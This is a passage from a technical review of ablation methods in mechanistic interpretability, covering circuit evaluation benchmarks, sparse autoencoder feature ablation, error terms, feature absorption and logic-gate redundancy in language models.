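The third circuit looks almost perfect under resample ablation but badly wrong under mean ablation. The ranking of the IOI circuits also changes depending on which values replace the ablated activations.

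Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. With zero ablation, the IOI task includes predicting a name rather than some other word, whereas with mean ablation over similar sentences it is only to choose between the names. The best circuit for a set of prompts therefore depends on the ablation and the score as well as the prompts.

Asking a precise question settles much of the disagreement about which ablation to use. For example, zero ablation would suit the question of what the model needs to produce the behaviour from scratch. Miller and colleagues accept part of this, saying that a circuit specified by edges needs an edge test. But two researchers with the same question could still average over different numbers of prompts or calculate percentages in a different order. Replacing an activation with a mean or with a resampled activation from the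 same sentences can also remove the same information but have different side effects.

Necessity may sometimes be less sensitive to these choices. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. With three possible sports, mean-ablating the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport. Keeping the circuit intact did not prevent the drop to 0% under resampling, so the circuit looked useless by that measure. But ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods.

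### Standardising the score

The benchmark *MIB* fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods of finding circuits. It covers IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and supplies a fixed corrupted partner for every prompt. It also separates two aims that the word "faithfulness" had covered. One is to find components that help the model succeed, and the other is to find all components that affect its behaviour, including harmful ones. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

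circuit performance ratio = ∫ f(k) dk

circuit-model distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In practice, *MIB* estimates them from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the model. A circuit that outperforms the model raises the first score but counts as an error in the second, for which 0 is ideal.

On IOI, random circuits had distances of 0.69 to 0.75 across four models. One version of EAP-IG, the gradient-based search that Li and Subramani also used, scored between 0.00 and 0.04. Methods did less well on harder tasks, such as the Challenge set of ARC school science questions, where the best distance for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18. These are large improvements over chance, but every score comes from keeping the circuit and ablating the rest, so a method could lead this benchmark with circuits that the model doesn't need.

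*MIB* also shows why measuring the necessity of each edge separately is a poor substitute. Besides the four ordinary models, it includes one that researchers trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. A good method should rank that circuit's edges above the others. When paired with an edge outside the circuit, a circuit edge ranked higher 81% of the time with the best method, 44% with random rankings, and only 28% when edges were ranked by the exact effect of ablating each one. This last method is slow and had to use fewer prompts, which may explain some of the failure. But *MIB* also points out that the effects of ablating single edges may not predict the effect of ablating several together.

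### Circuits that change with the prompts

Researchers who fix the ablation must still choose the prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their copying task the same and varied how common the words in the prompts were. They used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, and drew three datasets for each. They then ran the same search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

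The circuits had few edges in common. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared on average 38.5% of the edges that appeared in either, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Yet ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to 0.0% in 69 of the 75 cases. Such different circuits can all be necessary because they share a core of edges. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits gave 0% accuracy by themselves, and they helped on other bands almost as much as on their own band.

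The collapse therefore shows that each circuit includes something the model needs, but not that the model needs every edge in it. The collapse is also less informative for the smallest model, whose circuits contained 31% of all edges on average.

This study also found that testing whole components, which keeps all their outgoing connections instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the IOI circuit, testing edges gave a higher score than testing components, so researchers can't apply a standard correction when they have tested the wrong one.

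Larger changes to the prompts can expose real differences in mechanism. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. Of the 136 pairs, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity binding circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

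A drop like this shows that the circuit is no longer sufficient. It may still be necessary, for example if both kinds of question use it but questions about later objects also require other components. Testing this requires ablating the first circuit on the second set of prompts. A high disruption rate on one variant is also weak evidence about another.

### Circuits that get the right answer when the model doesn't

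A circuit can also fail to represent the model on prompts of the same kind. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compares the answers of circuits and models separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small rarely fails at IOI, so the test started with 100,000 prompts and used all 884 that the model got wrong, plus a sample of 10,000 that it got right. Under mean ablation, the original IOI circuit agreed with 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its errors. Since there were only two possible names, the circuit gave the right name on the other 84.8% of the errors. The three automatically found circuits agreed with 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors.

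Part of such a gap could arise because models tend to make errors when their margins are small, and a slight disturbance can then change the answer. The study therefore compared errors with correct answers that had similar margins. This removed much of the gap on some of *MIB*'s science questions, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit.

The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce came largely from heads outside it. A search for the most useful additions to the circuit chose 63 pairs of a head and a token position. On new prompts that included 225 errors, adding these pairs raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same kind, agreement on errors reached at most 41.3%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the experimenters replaced that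 information with the corresponding information for "snack", the extended circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

Heads that matter little for right answers can thus matter a great deal for wrong ones. A disruption rate doesn't measure this because it leaves out every prompt the intact model gets wrong. To learn whether a circuit is necessary for the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, researchers should also ablate it on those prompts and count how many wrong answers change.

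## Ablating features found by sparse autoencoders

Features come from a second network, the SAE, whereas heads and neurons are parts of the model. The SAE approximates the model's activations, and another training run would have produced somewhat different features. Ablating a feature may therefore change few answers because of how the SAE divided up the activation, even if the model has only one way of computing the answer.

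### Subtracting a feature

At one layer and token position, an SAE rewrites the activation x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

Everything before ε is the reconstruction, x̂. The error term ε = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The equation holds exactly because ε is simply the remainder, so a researcher can remove feature j by subtracting its strength times its direction:

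x′ = x − fⱼdⱼ

Some programs instead encode the activation, set fⱼ to zero, decode the result and add the error ε back. A program that skips the last step produces x − fⱼdⱼ − ε, so it measures the effect of removing the feature and the error together.

Suppose x = (3.0, 1.2), b = 0, and the SAE finds two active features, d₁ = (1, 0) with strength 2 and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with strength 1. The reconstruction is (2.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.4). Removing the first feature while keeping the error term gives (1.0, 1.2), but dropping the error term as well gives (0.6, 0.8). If the model gives the right answer only when the second coordinate is above 1, dropping the error term makes the model answer wrongly, even though the first feature contributes nothing to that coordinate.

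Another way to avoid this mistake is to leave the error term out of both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does this to measure the effects of single features, comparing the reconstruction with and without each feature. This isolates the feature's effect, but the baseline is no longer the intact model. A disruption rate counts prompts that the intact model gets right, so it's better to keep the error term in both runs when measuring one.

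Zeroing a feature is usually less disruptive than zeroing a head, because most features already have a strength of zero on most tokens. But if a feature is active on nearly every prompt in the task, zeroing it also removes a constant that later components may rely on. Mean ablation avoids this by subtracting (fⱼ − μⱼ)dⱼ, where μⱼ is the feature's average strength on a reference set.

The subtraction also has to happen before the model moves the information elsewhere. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word. After layer 17, ablations at the word itself had little effect, because attention had already copied the letter information to the end of the prompt.

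### How researchers find sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They treated each feature and each error term, at each token position, as a node in the model's graph. To find the nodes that matter for verb agreement, they used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and defined the score m as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in m when the node takes its corrupted value during an otherwise clean run. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every node, so they estimated it with integrated gradients, the method behind EAP-IG, using ten points between the two activations. Attribution patching takes less compute because it uses only the gradient at the clean activation, but it underestimates effects in the earliest layers.

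They kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value, and filtered the edges the same way. For sentences built from a template, they averaged each node's effect separately at each position. For ordinary text, where positions don't correspond, they summed each feature's effects over all positions before averaging. They then scored the circuits on held-out sentences with the faithfulness and completeness formulas described earlier, which use mean ablation.

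The circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" has two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the start of the relative clause help carry this information to the end of the clause. Ablating one pathway might therefore leave many answers unchanged, which would reflect redundancy in the model rather than in the SAE.

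Removing features can also have a fairly specific effect. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced test data, its output matched the profession 61.9% of the time and the gender 87.4% of the time. After they ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession, it matched the profession 88.5% of the time and the gender 54.0% of the time. Those features were therefore necessary for the classifier's reliance on gender but not for its ability to predict professions.

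### What the error term may contain

When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error terms from their verb agreement circuits, performance collapsed, and adding more features could not fully restore it. Removing the error terms for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything earlier components have written, so an error there can include information from many layers.

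The features alone were therefore not sufficient for the behaviour. Some were still necessary, since ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour even with every error term left in place. So a circuit diagram that omits the error terms can identify necessary features while leaving out much of what the model uses.

Removing the errors gives later components activations that never occur in normal use, which can itself impair performance, so the collapse doesn't prove that the errors contain information about verb agreement. If they do, ablating features will understate how much the behaviour depends on that layer.

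Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose a test for this. They delete the whole reconstruction, replace it with its average and keep the error:

x′ = E[x̂] + ε

They compare the damage with that of mean ablation, which replaces x with E[x] = E[x̂] + E[ε]. The two interventions differ only in the error term, which still varies between prompts in the first and is constant in the second. If both do equal damage, the model can't make use of whatever prompt-specific information is left in the error. The score is

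necessity of the reconstruction = (drop in logit difference after deleting it) / (drop under mean ablation)

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5, mean ablation reduces it to 0.5, and deleting the reconstruction reduces it to 1.1. The score is (3.5 − 1.1) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the error still preserves a fifth of the logit difference that mean ablation removes.

Makelov and colleagues applied the test to groups of heads in the IOI circuit. For comparison, they built a supervised dictionary from the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two names in each sentence. Each feature is the average activation on sentences with a given property, such as "Mary" being the right answer, minus the overall average. This dictionary scored well. SAEs trained on IOI sentences did noticeably worse, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. The result for the web-text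 SAEs is more relevant to most research, since published SAEs are usually trained on general text.

A good score shows that the dictionary as a whole captures the information, but not that any single feature corresponds to a concept, so it is best used as a preliminary check. If an SAE fails this check, a low disruption rate from ablating its features is weak evidence that the model doesn't need the information.

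### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can pass that test and still divide one direction in the model among several features, which is called feature splitting. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with lower-case "l" and upper-case "L". A researcher who mistook the lower-case feature for a general "starts with L" feature and ablated it would see no effect on "London", and might wrongly conclude that the model has another way to identify the letter.

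Absorption is harder to notice because the exceptions look arbitrary. Another SAE had a feature that was active on most words starting with "S" but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations), about a fifth of the first feature's similarity. But its activation was about five times the first feature's typical activation, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

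The "short" feature also represents the word itself, so ablating it could have broken the behaviour by removing the word's identity. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature and ablated the rest. The effect disappeared, so the first-letter component was responsible for it.

Absorption follows from the penalty on feature strengths. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular directions d₀ and d₁ of length 1, each with strength 1 on the word "short". An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs a total strength of 2 to reconstruct this activation. An SAE with a single feature in the direction (d₀ + d₁)/√2 needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The combined feature therefore gives a smaller penalty whenever "short" occurs, and the SAE can keep the "starts with S" feature for other words.

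Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when one occurred only together with another, more general direction, the SAE merged the two into one feature and stopped activating the general direction's own feature whenever both were present. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at a time.

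Their absorption rate is the fraction of words correctly classified by a linear probe that meet three conditions: all the main features for that letter are inactive, ablating one other feature has a much larger effect than ablating any other, and that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate probably understates absorption because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is only weakly active.

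If fⱼ = 0 on a prompt, subtracting fⱼdⱼ changes nothing, so ablating the feature can't disrupt the answer. Suppose a "starts with S" feature is active on 80 of 100 prompts, and ablating it disrupts the answers to all 80. The disruption rate is 80%, but the other 20 answers aren't evidence of a second route in the model, because the feature was already inactive on those prompts. Researchers should therefore record the feature's strength on every prompt and report a separate disruption rate for the prompts where it was active.

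Makelov and colleagues show that an SAE can spread information across many features even when the model represents it more simply. With their supervised dictionary, exchanging one feature for another at each location was enough to change a name or the order of the names, and the result matched that of inserting real activations more than 80% of the time. With SAEs trained on web text, it often took 32 or more features to get a statistically significant effect. These SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on IOI sentences with their feature directions fixed at random. The need for so many features therefore reflects the SAEs more than redundancy in GPT-2 small.

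An SAE may also fail to learn a feature. The input that determines where name mover head 10.0 attends includes both names, and ablating either one changed the logit difference by about 0.5. But SAEs trained on this input learned many features for the right name and few for the repeated one. The directions for the right name were slightly larger, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name. They call this effect feature occlusion. A search limited to the SAE's interpretable features would miss the repeated name, though the head depends on it about as much as on the right name.

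### Single-token features in three SAE families

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of single-feature ablation so far in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied features associated with one word or token, because it is clear which output such a feature should affect. For the ablations, they chose features whose direction was unusually close to one token's embedding. They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each feature wherever it was active, and measured the change in its token's logit. The control was a random feature from the same SAE whose average strength when active was within a factor of two of the ablated feature's.

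The experiment covered seven combinations of a model and an SAE family (a set of SAEs that share a training recipe). In 178 of the 208 layers tested, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating the controls did, after correction for the number of tests. Cho and colleagues also measured what they call recovery, which is whether the token's average rank stayed within about twice its original value. They computed the rank by applying the model's output matrix directly to the altered activation, a method known as the logit lens.

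| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Features whose token roughly kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
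| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The results from the 178 layers are good evidence that these features contribute to their token's logit, but weaker evidence that any answer depends on them. In Gemma 2 2B with GemmaScope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Across all the models, only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers. We should also expect some drop because a direction close to a token's embedding can raise that token's logit directly. Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison with controls equally close to an embedding, and the result remained significant in eight of nine cases.

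The name "recovery" is slightly misleading. The rank is read at the same layer as the ablation, so it can't show later components compensating for the ablation. A high figure means that the rest of the activation still favours the token about as much as before. Cho and colleagues attribute this to other features that carry similar information, but it could also occur because the removed feature was weak or the error term favoured the token.

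The LlamaScope SAEs were tested on different models from the others, so their figures don't allow a clean comparison between families. Gemma 3 1B gives better evidence. On that model, the token roughly kept its rank for 90.8% of GemmaScope features and 68.4% of BatchTopK features, and the number of significant layers differed by a factor of two. Cho and colleagues could not determine which part of the training recipe is responsible for these differences. Across 627 pairs of features for the same tokens, BatchTopK features had larger effects on later layers than GemmaScope features. But in a small test that changed only the SAE's activation function, features from SAEs with the type used in GemmaScope had the larger effects.

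### Nine features for one task

Ablating several features together reduces the problem of splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested this on tasks that Gemma 2 2B has to learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, Word Content, the examples might show that any list containing "produce" and "smell" has the label "find". The model then has to label a new list that mixes both words with unrelated ones.

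The experimenters used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the residual stream after layer 12. A ReLU SAE penalises large feature strengths, a TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of active features, and a Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries of different sizes. For each task, the experimenters selected the features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts and recurred across nearly all sets of examples. They ablated all these features at that position and kept the error term.

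Each control was a set of the same number of other features, matched on how often and how strongly they were active. Matching on activity matters because most features are inactive on any one prompt, so removing a random set would often do nothing. The table gives accuracy after ablation on prompts that the intact model got right, with the average over 20 control sets in brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
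|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translate a word | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

The TopK result for Word Content came from ablating only nine features. The intact model got all these prompts right, and the disruption rate after ablation was 81.6%, compared with 6.4% for the controls. This is strong evidence that the nine features are jointly necessary, but it doesn't show that each one is necessary, because the experiment removed them all together.

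The results also depend heavily on the type of SAE. For the copying task, ablating five ReLU features gave a disruption rate of 4.3%, while ablating five TopK features gave 34.9%. A researcher with only the ReLU SAE might have concluded that the task hardly depends on recurring features at this layer. The model, layer, prompts and number of features were the same, so the difference must come from how the two SAEs divide the activation into features.

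The selected features in these experiments were active on nearly all prompts, so setting them to zero removed a near-constant contribution as well as any information that varied between prompts. The measured effect may therefore arise because later components depend on the constant, as with the attention head that mattered only under zero ablation. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation would help distinguish the effect of removing the constant from the effect of removing the varying information.

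### Repeating an ablation with another training seed

SAEs can differ even when only the random seed changes. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating corresponding features in SAEs trained with different seeds has the same effect. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to language models.

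Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, which varied the model, the layer or the number of features. He sampled 128 features from each SAE and paired each one with a feature in every other SAE of the same setting, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. If ablating a feature changes the model's output by δ, and ablating its partner changes it by δ′, then

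output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over images. A pair passes if this is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first. The share that passed was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many features. Almost none passed in the controls, which included SAEs with random directions and shuffled pairs.

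Pointing the same way is not enough, because two features can add the same direction on different parts of an image. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that Li classed as strong matches still failed. He also found a check that doesn't require running the later layers. It compares what the two features add to the activation:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' strengths across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and overall strengths are identical, c = r = 1, and ρ must be at least 0.875 for the layer error to stay within 0.25. This rule wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can't replace the full test entirely, because one pair agreed at the layer but consistently differed at the output.

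Splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the original feature with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features, the share of passes rose by only about two percentage points. In most failed cases, then, even a combination of the second SAE's features was not a close equivalent. A claim that a model needs a particular feature should therefore either hold for SAEs trained with different seeds or be limited to a specific SAE.

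### Choosing which features to ablate

A low disruption rate can also result from ablating the wrong features. Researchers often choose features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, but correlation is a poor guide to what an ablation will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect.

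They prove a more general version of this point. Ordinary prompts show how the output responds to only those combinations of activations that occur naturally, but an ablation may produce one that doesn't. Without further assumptions, we can't even determine from ordinary prompts whether such an ablation will raise or lower the output.

Gradients provide the missing information for small changes. If F is the output and ∇F its gradient with respect to the activation, the predicted effect of setting feature j to zero is

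−E[fⱼ (dⱼ · ∇F)]

added up over token positions. Guo and colleagues compared this with predictions from a linear probe in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For ablations of single features that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%.

The probe's figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe used only the feature's strength at the last position, so it predicted no effect for features that were active only at earlier positions. These predictions are still failures, because such features can affect the answer through attention. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe almost entirely missed the estimated effect of about a third of the features picked by an activation-based importance score.

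In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by importance score barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The 23rd-ranked feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer, so it influenced the output without being necessary for it.

Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficients. But the gradient is only a local estimate. When Guo and colleagues instead added a feature's direction at five times its maximum observed strength, the gradient-based prediction was badly wrong for most features. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing candidate features, but the researcher still has to ablate those features and count the changed answers.

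Averages can also hide effects that vary between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* found that removing a feature rarely changes the logits in a consistent direction across prompts. This was especially true of features for tasks such as copying, where the right output depends on the prompt. If ablating such a feature lowers the logit for "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, the average effect on either name may be small even though the ablation disrupts both answers. Measuring the margin of each prompt's right answer would show this disruption.

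### Features compared with neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems. They need no second network, so they have no error term and don't change with an SAE's training seed. Arora and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should use them more. In their verb agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about as small as circuits of SAE features with the same faithfulness and completeness. They suggest that these neurons work well because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which favors aligning useful information with single neurons.

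Comparing circuits by size can also be unfair to neurons, because a sparse feature circuit may include error terms, each of which counts as one node but is a whole vector that can carry a lot of information. Arora and colleagues' main comparison, however, used SAEs from LlamaScope, the family in which removing a single-token feature usually left the token near its original rank. Better SAEs might do better, although results for two Gemma 2 models with GemmaScope SAEs supported the same conclusion.

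Single neurons can have large and understandable effects. Arora and colleagues put 50 questions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For most of the questions, changing the strength of just one neuron in layer 23 made the model name the state instead of its capital. An automatically generated description had already linked this neuron to statements about state capitals.

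The main argument for features is that they are easier to interpret. Human raters in Marks and colleagues' study found features significantly more interpretable than neurons, though the neurons in that comparison were coordinates of the model's activations rather than the units inside MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to understand easily. On the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. SAEs can also describe the residual stream and attention outputs, which MLP neurons don't cover.

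Ablating neurons is therefore safer for testing whether a behaviour depends on a particular part of the model, while ablating features is more useful for testing whether it depends on a particular kind of information. Doing both can help explain a low disruption rate. If ablating a few neurons breaks the behaviour but ablating the corresponding features in the same layer does not, the SAE has probably split up or missed information that the behaviour depends on.

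## How redundancy lowers measured necessity

The disruption rate may also be low because another part of the intact model already supplies the same information. This redundancy differs from the kind an SAE creates by splitting features, and from backup heads that take over only after an ablation.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes redundancy with three kinds of logic gate. A gate consists of a component that receives information and the components that send it. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all of its senders. In an OR gate, any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount.

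Suppose two features, a and b, each have the value 1 when active and 0 when ablated, and the answer changes when the margin falls below zero:

| Gate | Margin | Both active | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4·min(a, b) − 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| OR | 4·max(a, b) − 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| ADDER | 2a + 2b − 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Removing both features changes the answer in every row, so the pair is always necessary. Removing only one gives a disruption rate of 100% for the AND gate and 0% for the other two. The margin distinguishes OR from ADDER, since it stays at 3 for the OR gate but falls by two thirds for the ADDER gate.

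The last column measures how far the effects of two ablations depart from simple addition:

interaction = joint drop in margin − sum of the two single drops

The interaction is 4 − (0 + 0) = 4 for the OR gate, 4 − (4 + 4) = −4 for the AND gate, and 4 − (2 + 2) = 0 for the ADDER gate. A positive interaction means that single ablations understate the pair's joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the noising effect minus the denoising effect, which has the opposite sign when there are only two components.

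Researchers should calculate the interaction from margins rather than disruption rates, because the cut-off at zero can make two independent contributions look like substitutes. In the ADDER row, as in the OR row, each single ablation disrupts 0% of answers and the joint ablation disrupts 100%.

Single ablations reveal even less when more features are involved. If 20 features each add 0.2 to a margin that would be −1 without them, the answer changes only once 16 of them are ablated. Ablating pairs can also miss redundancy. In an OR gate with three senders, removing any two leaves the margin at 3, so every pair has an interaction of zero even though the three are redundant.

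Ordinary network operations can produce ADDER, OR and AND gates. Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed a single unit. If the unit outputs the sum of its inputs, it is an ADDER. If each head sends 1 and the unit's output can't exceed 1, it is an OR gate, because adding the second head's input doesn't change the output. If the unit outputs 0 until the sum exceeds 1, it is an AND gate.

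### Why a small, faithful circuit can look unnecessary

Noising one sender has no effect on an OR gate. In the example, denoising one sender raises the margin from −1 to 3 for the OR gate and to 1 for the ADDER gate, but leaves it at −1 for the AND gate. Chen and colleagues prove that if the receiver feeds directly into the output, noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates.

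Most circuit searches use noising, and how much of an OR gate they find depends on the method:

| Search method | Branches found in an OR gate with two senders |
|---|---|
| Remove edges one at a time and leave unimportant ones out (Conmy and colleagues' search) | One, depending on the order of removal |
| Train a mask over all edges (Edge Pruning) | One, depending on the mask's starting values |
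| Estimate each edge's effect from gradients with all other edges clean (edge attribution patching, or EAP) | None |

The first method keeps one branch because its removals accumulate. Removing branch a changes nothing, so the search leaves it out. When the search then tests branch b, a is no longer there to compensate, so b looks essential.

Keeping one branch is right if the goal is the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness, because that circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. In the OR example, a circuit containing only a is perfectly faithful, but ablating it disrupts nothing because the other branch remains, as with heads A1 and A2 in the two-route model.

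The smallest set of edges whose removal does the most damage instead contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one edge of each AND gate, since removing one edge is enough to break the gate. A search that minimises the number of edges therefore has to favour either sufficiency or necessity wherever the model contains AND or OR gates.

Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in each of the three search methods and tested the resulting circuits in GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun. They compared circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size, most clearly for EAP. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful overall, so faithfulness scores would have been little help in detecting missing branches.

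The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues extracted circuits with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges extracted with Edge Pruning, noising alone produced about 90 more disagreements per pair than the combined method. The difference was 22 with Conmy and colleagues' search and 5 with EAP. This fits the theory, because Edge Pruning and the search choose one branch of an OR gate more or less arbitrarily, while EAP chooses none. Large differences between seeds may therefore indicate redundancy.

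### How common each gate is

Running both kinds of search also helps classify edges. Chen and colleagues label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. With Conmy and colleagues' search, the three types were almost equally common, so roughly a third of the edges belonged to OR gates. With EAP and Edge Pruning, OR edges were much rarer. Edge Pruning also found few AND edges, probably because it evaluates edges individually and each edge gets only part of the credit for its gate.

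These shares therefore reflect the search method as much as the model. They also depend on comparing noising and denoising circuits of equal size. If the denoising circuit is much larger, it includes ADDER edges that the noising circuit lacks, and the method misclassifies them as OR edges.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same component of the IOI circuit. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this only weakly confirms the label, because the method identifies OR edges partly by their small effect under noising.

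The functions of the sending heads are better evidence that the gate labels are meaningful. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same function, as when several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually received edges from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate token head and a head that attends to the previous token.

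The three name movers' connections to the output formed an ADDER gate. This is nearly inevitable, because the logits are a linear function of the final residual stream apart from a layer norm, and no later component can respond when a researcher cuts one of these connections. Later heads can respond when a researcher ablates whole heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating the eleven name movers and backup heads together lowered the IOI margin by 1.30, but the effects of ablating each head alone add up to only 0.67. The interaction of 0.63 has the sign of an OR gate, though part of it reflects the backup heads' response to the ablation.

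### Redundant units, features and circuits

When many units carry the same information, ablating one of them gives only weak evidence of whether the model needs that information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP units perform explicit logical operations. One unit distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words, yet ablating its output changed the next-token loss by less than 0.001. The experimenters then removed the direction for this distinction from the first layer's entire output, which deletes it from every unit at once. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. The model therefore needs the distinction but not that particular unit. A random direction usually carries so little information that removing it does almost nothing, which makes the factor of 148 less impressive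 than it looks.

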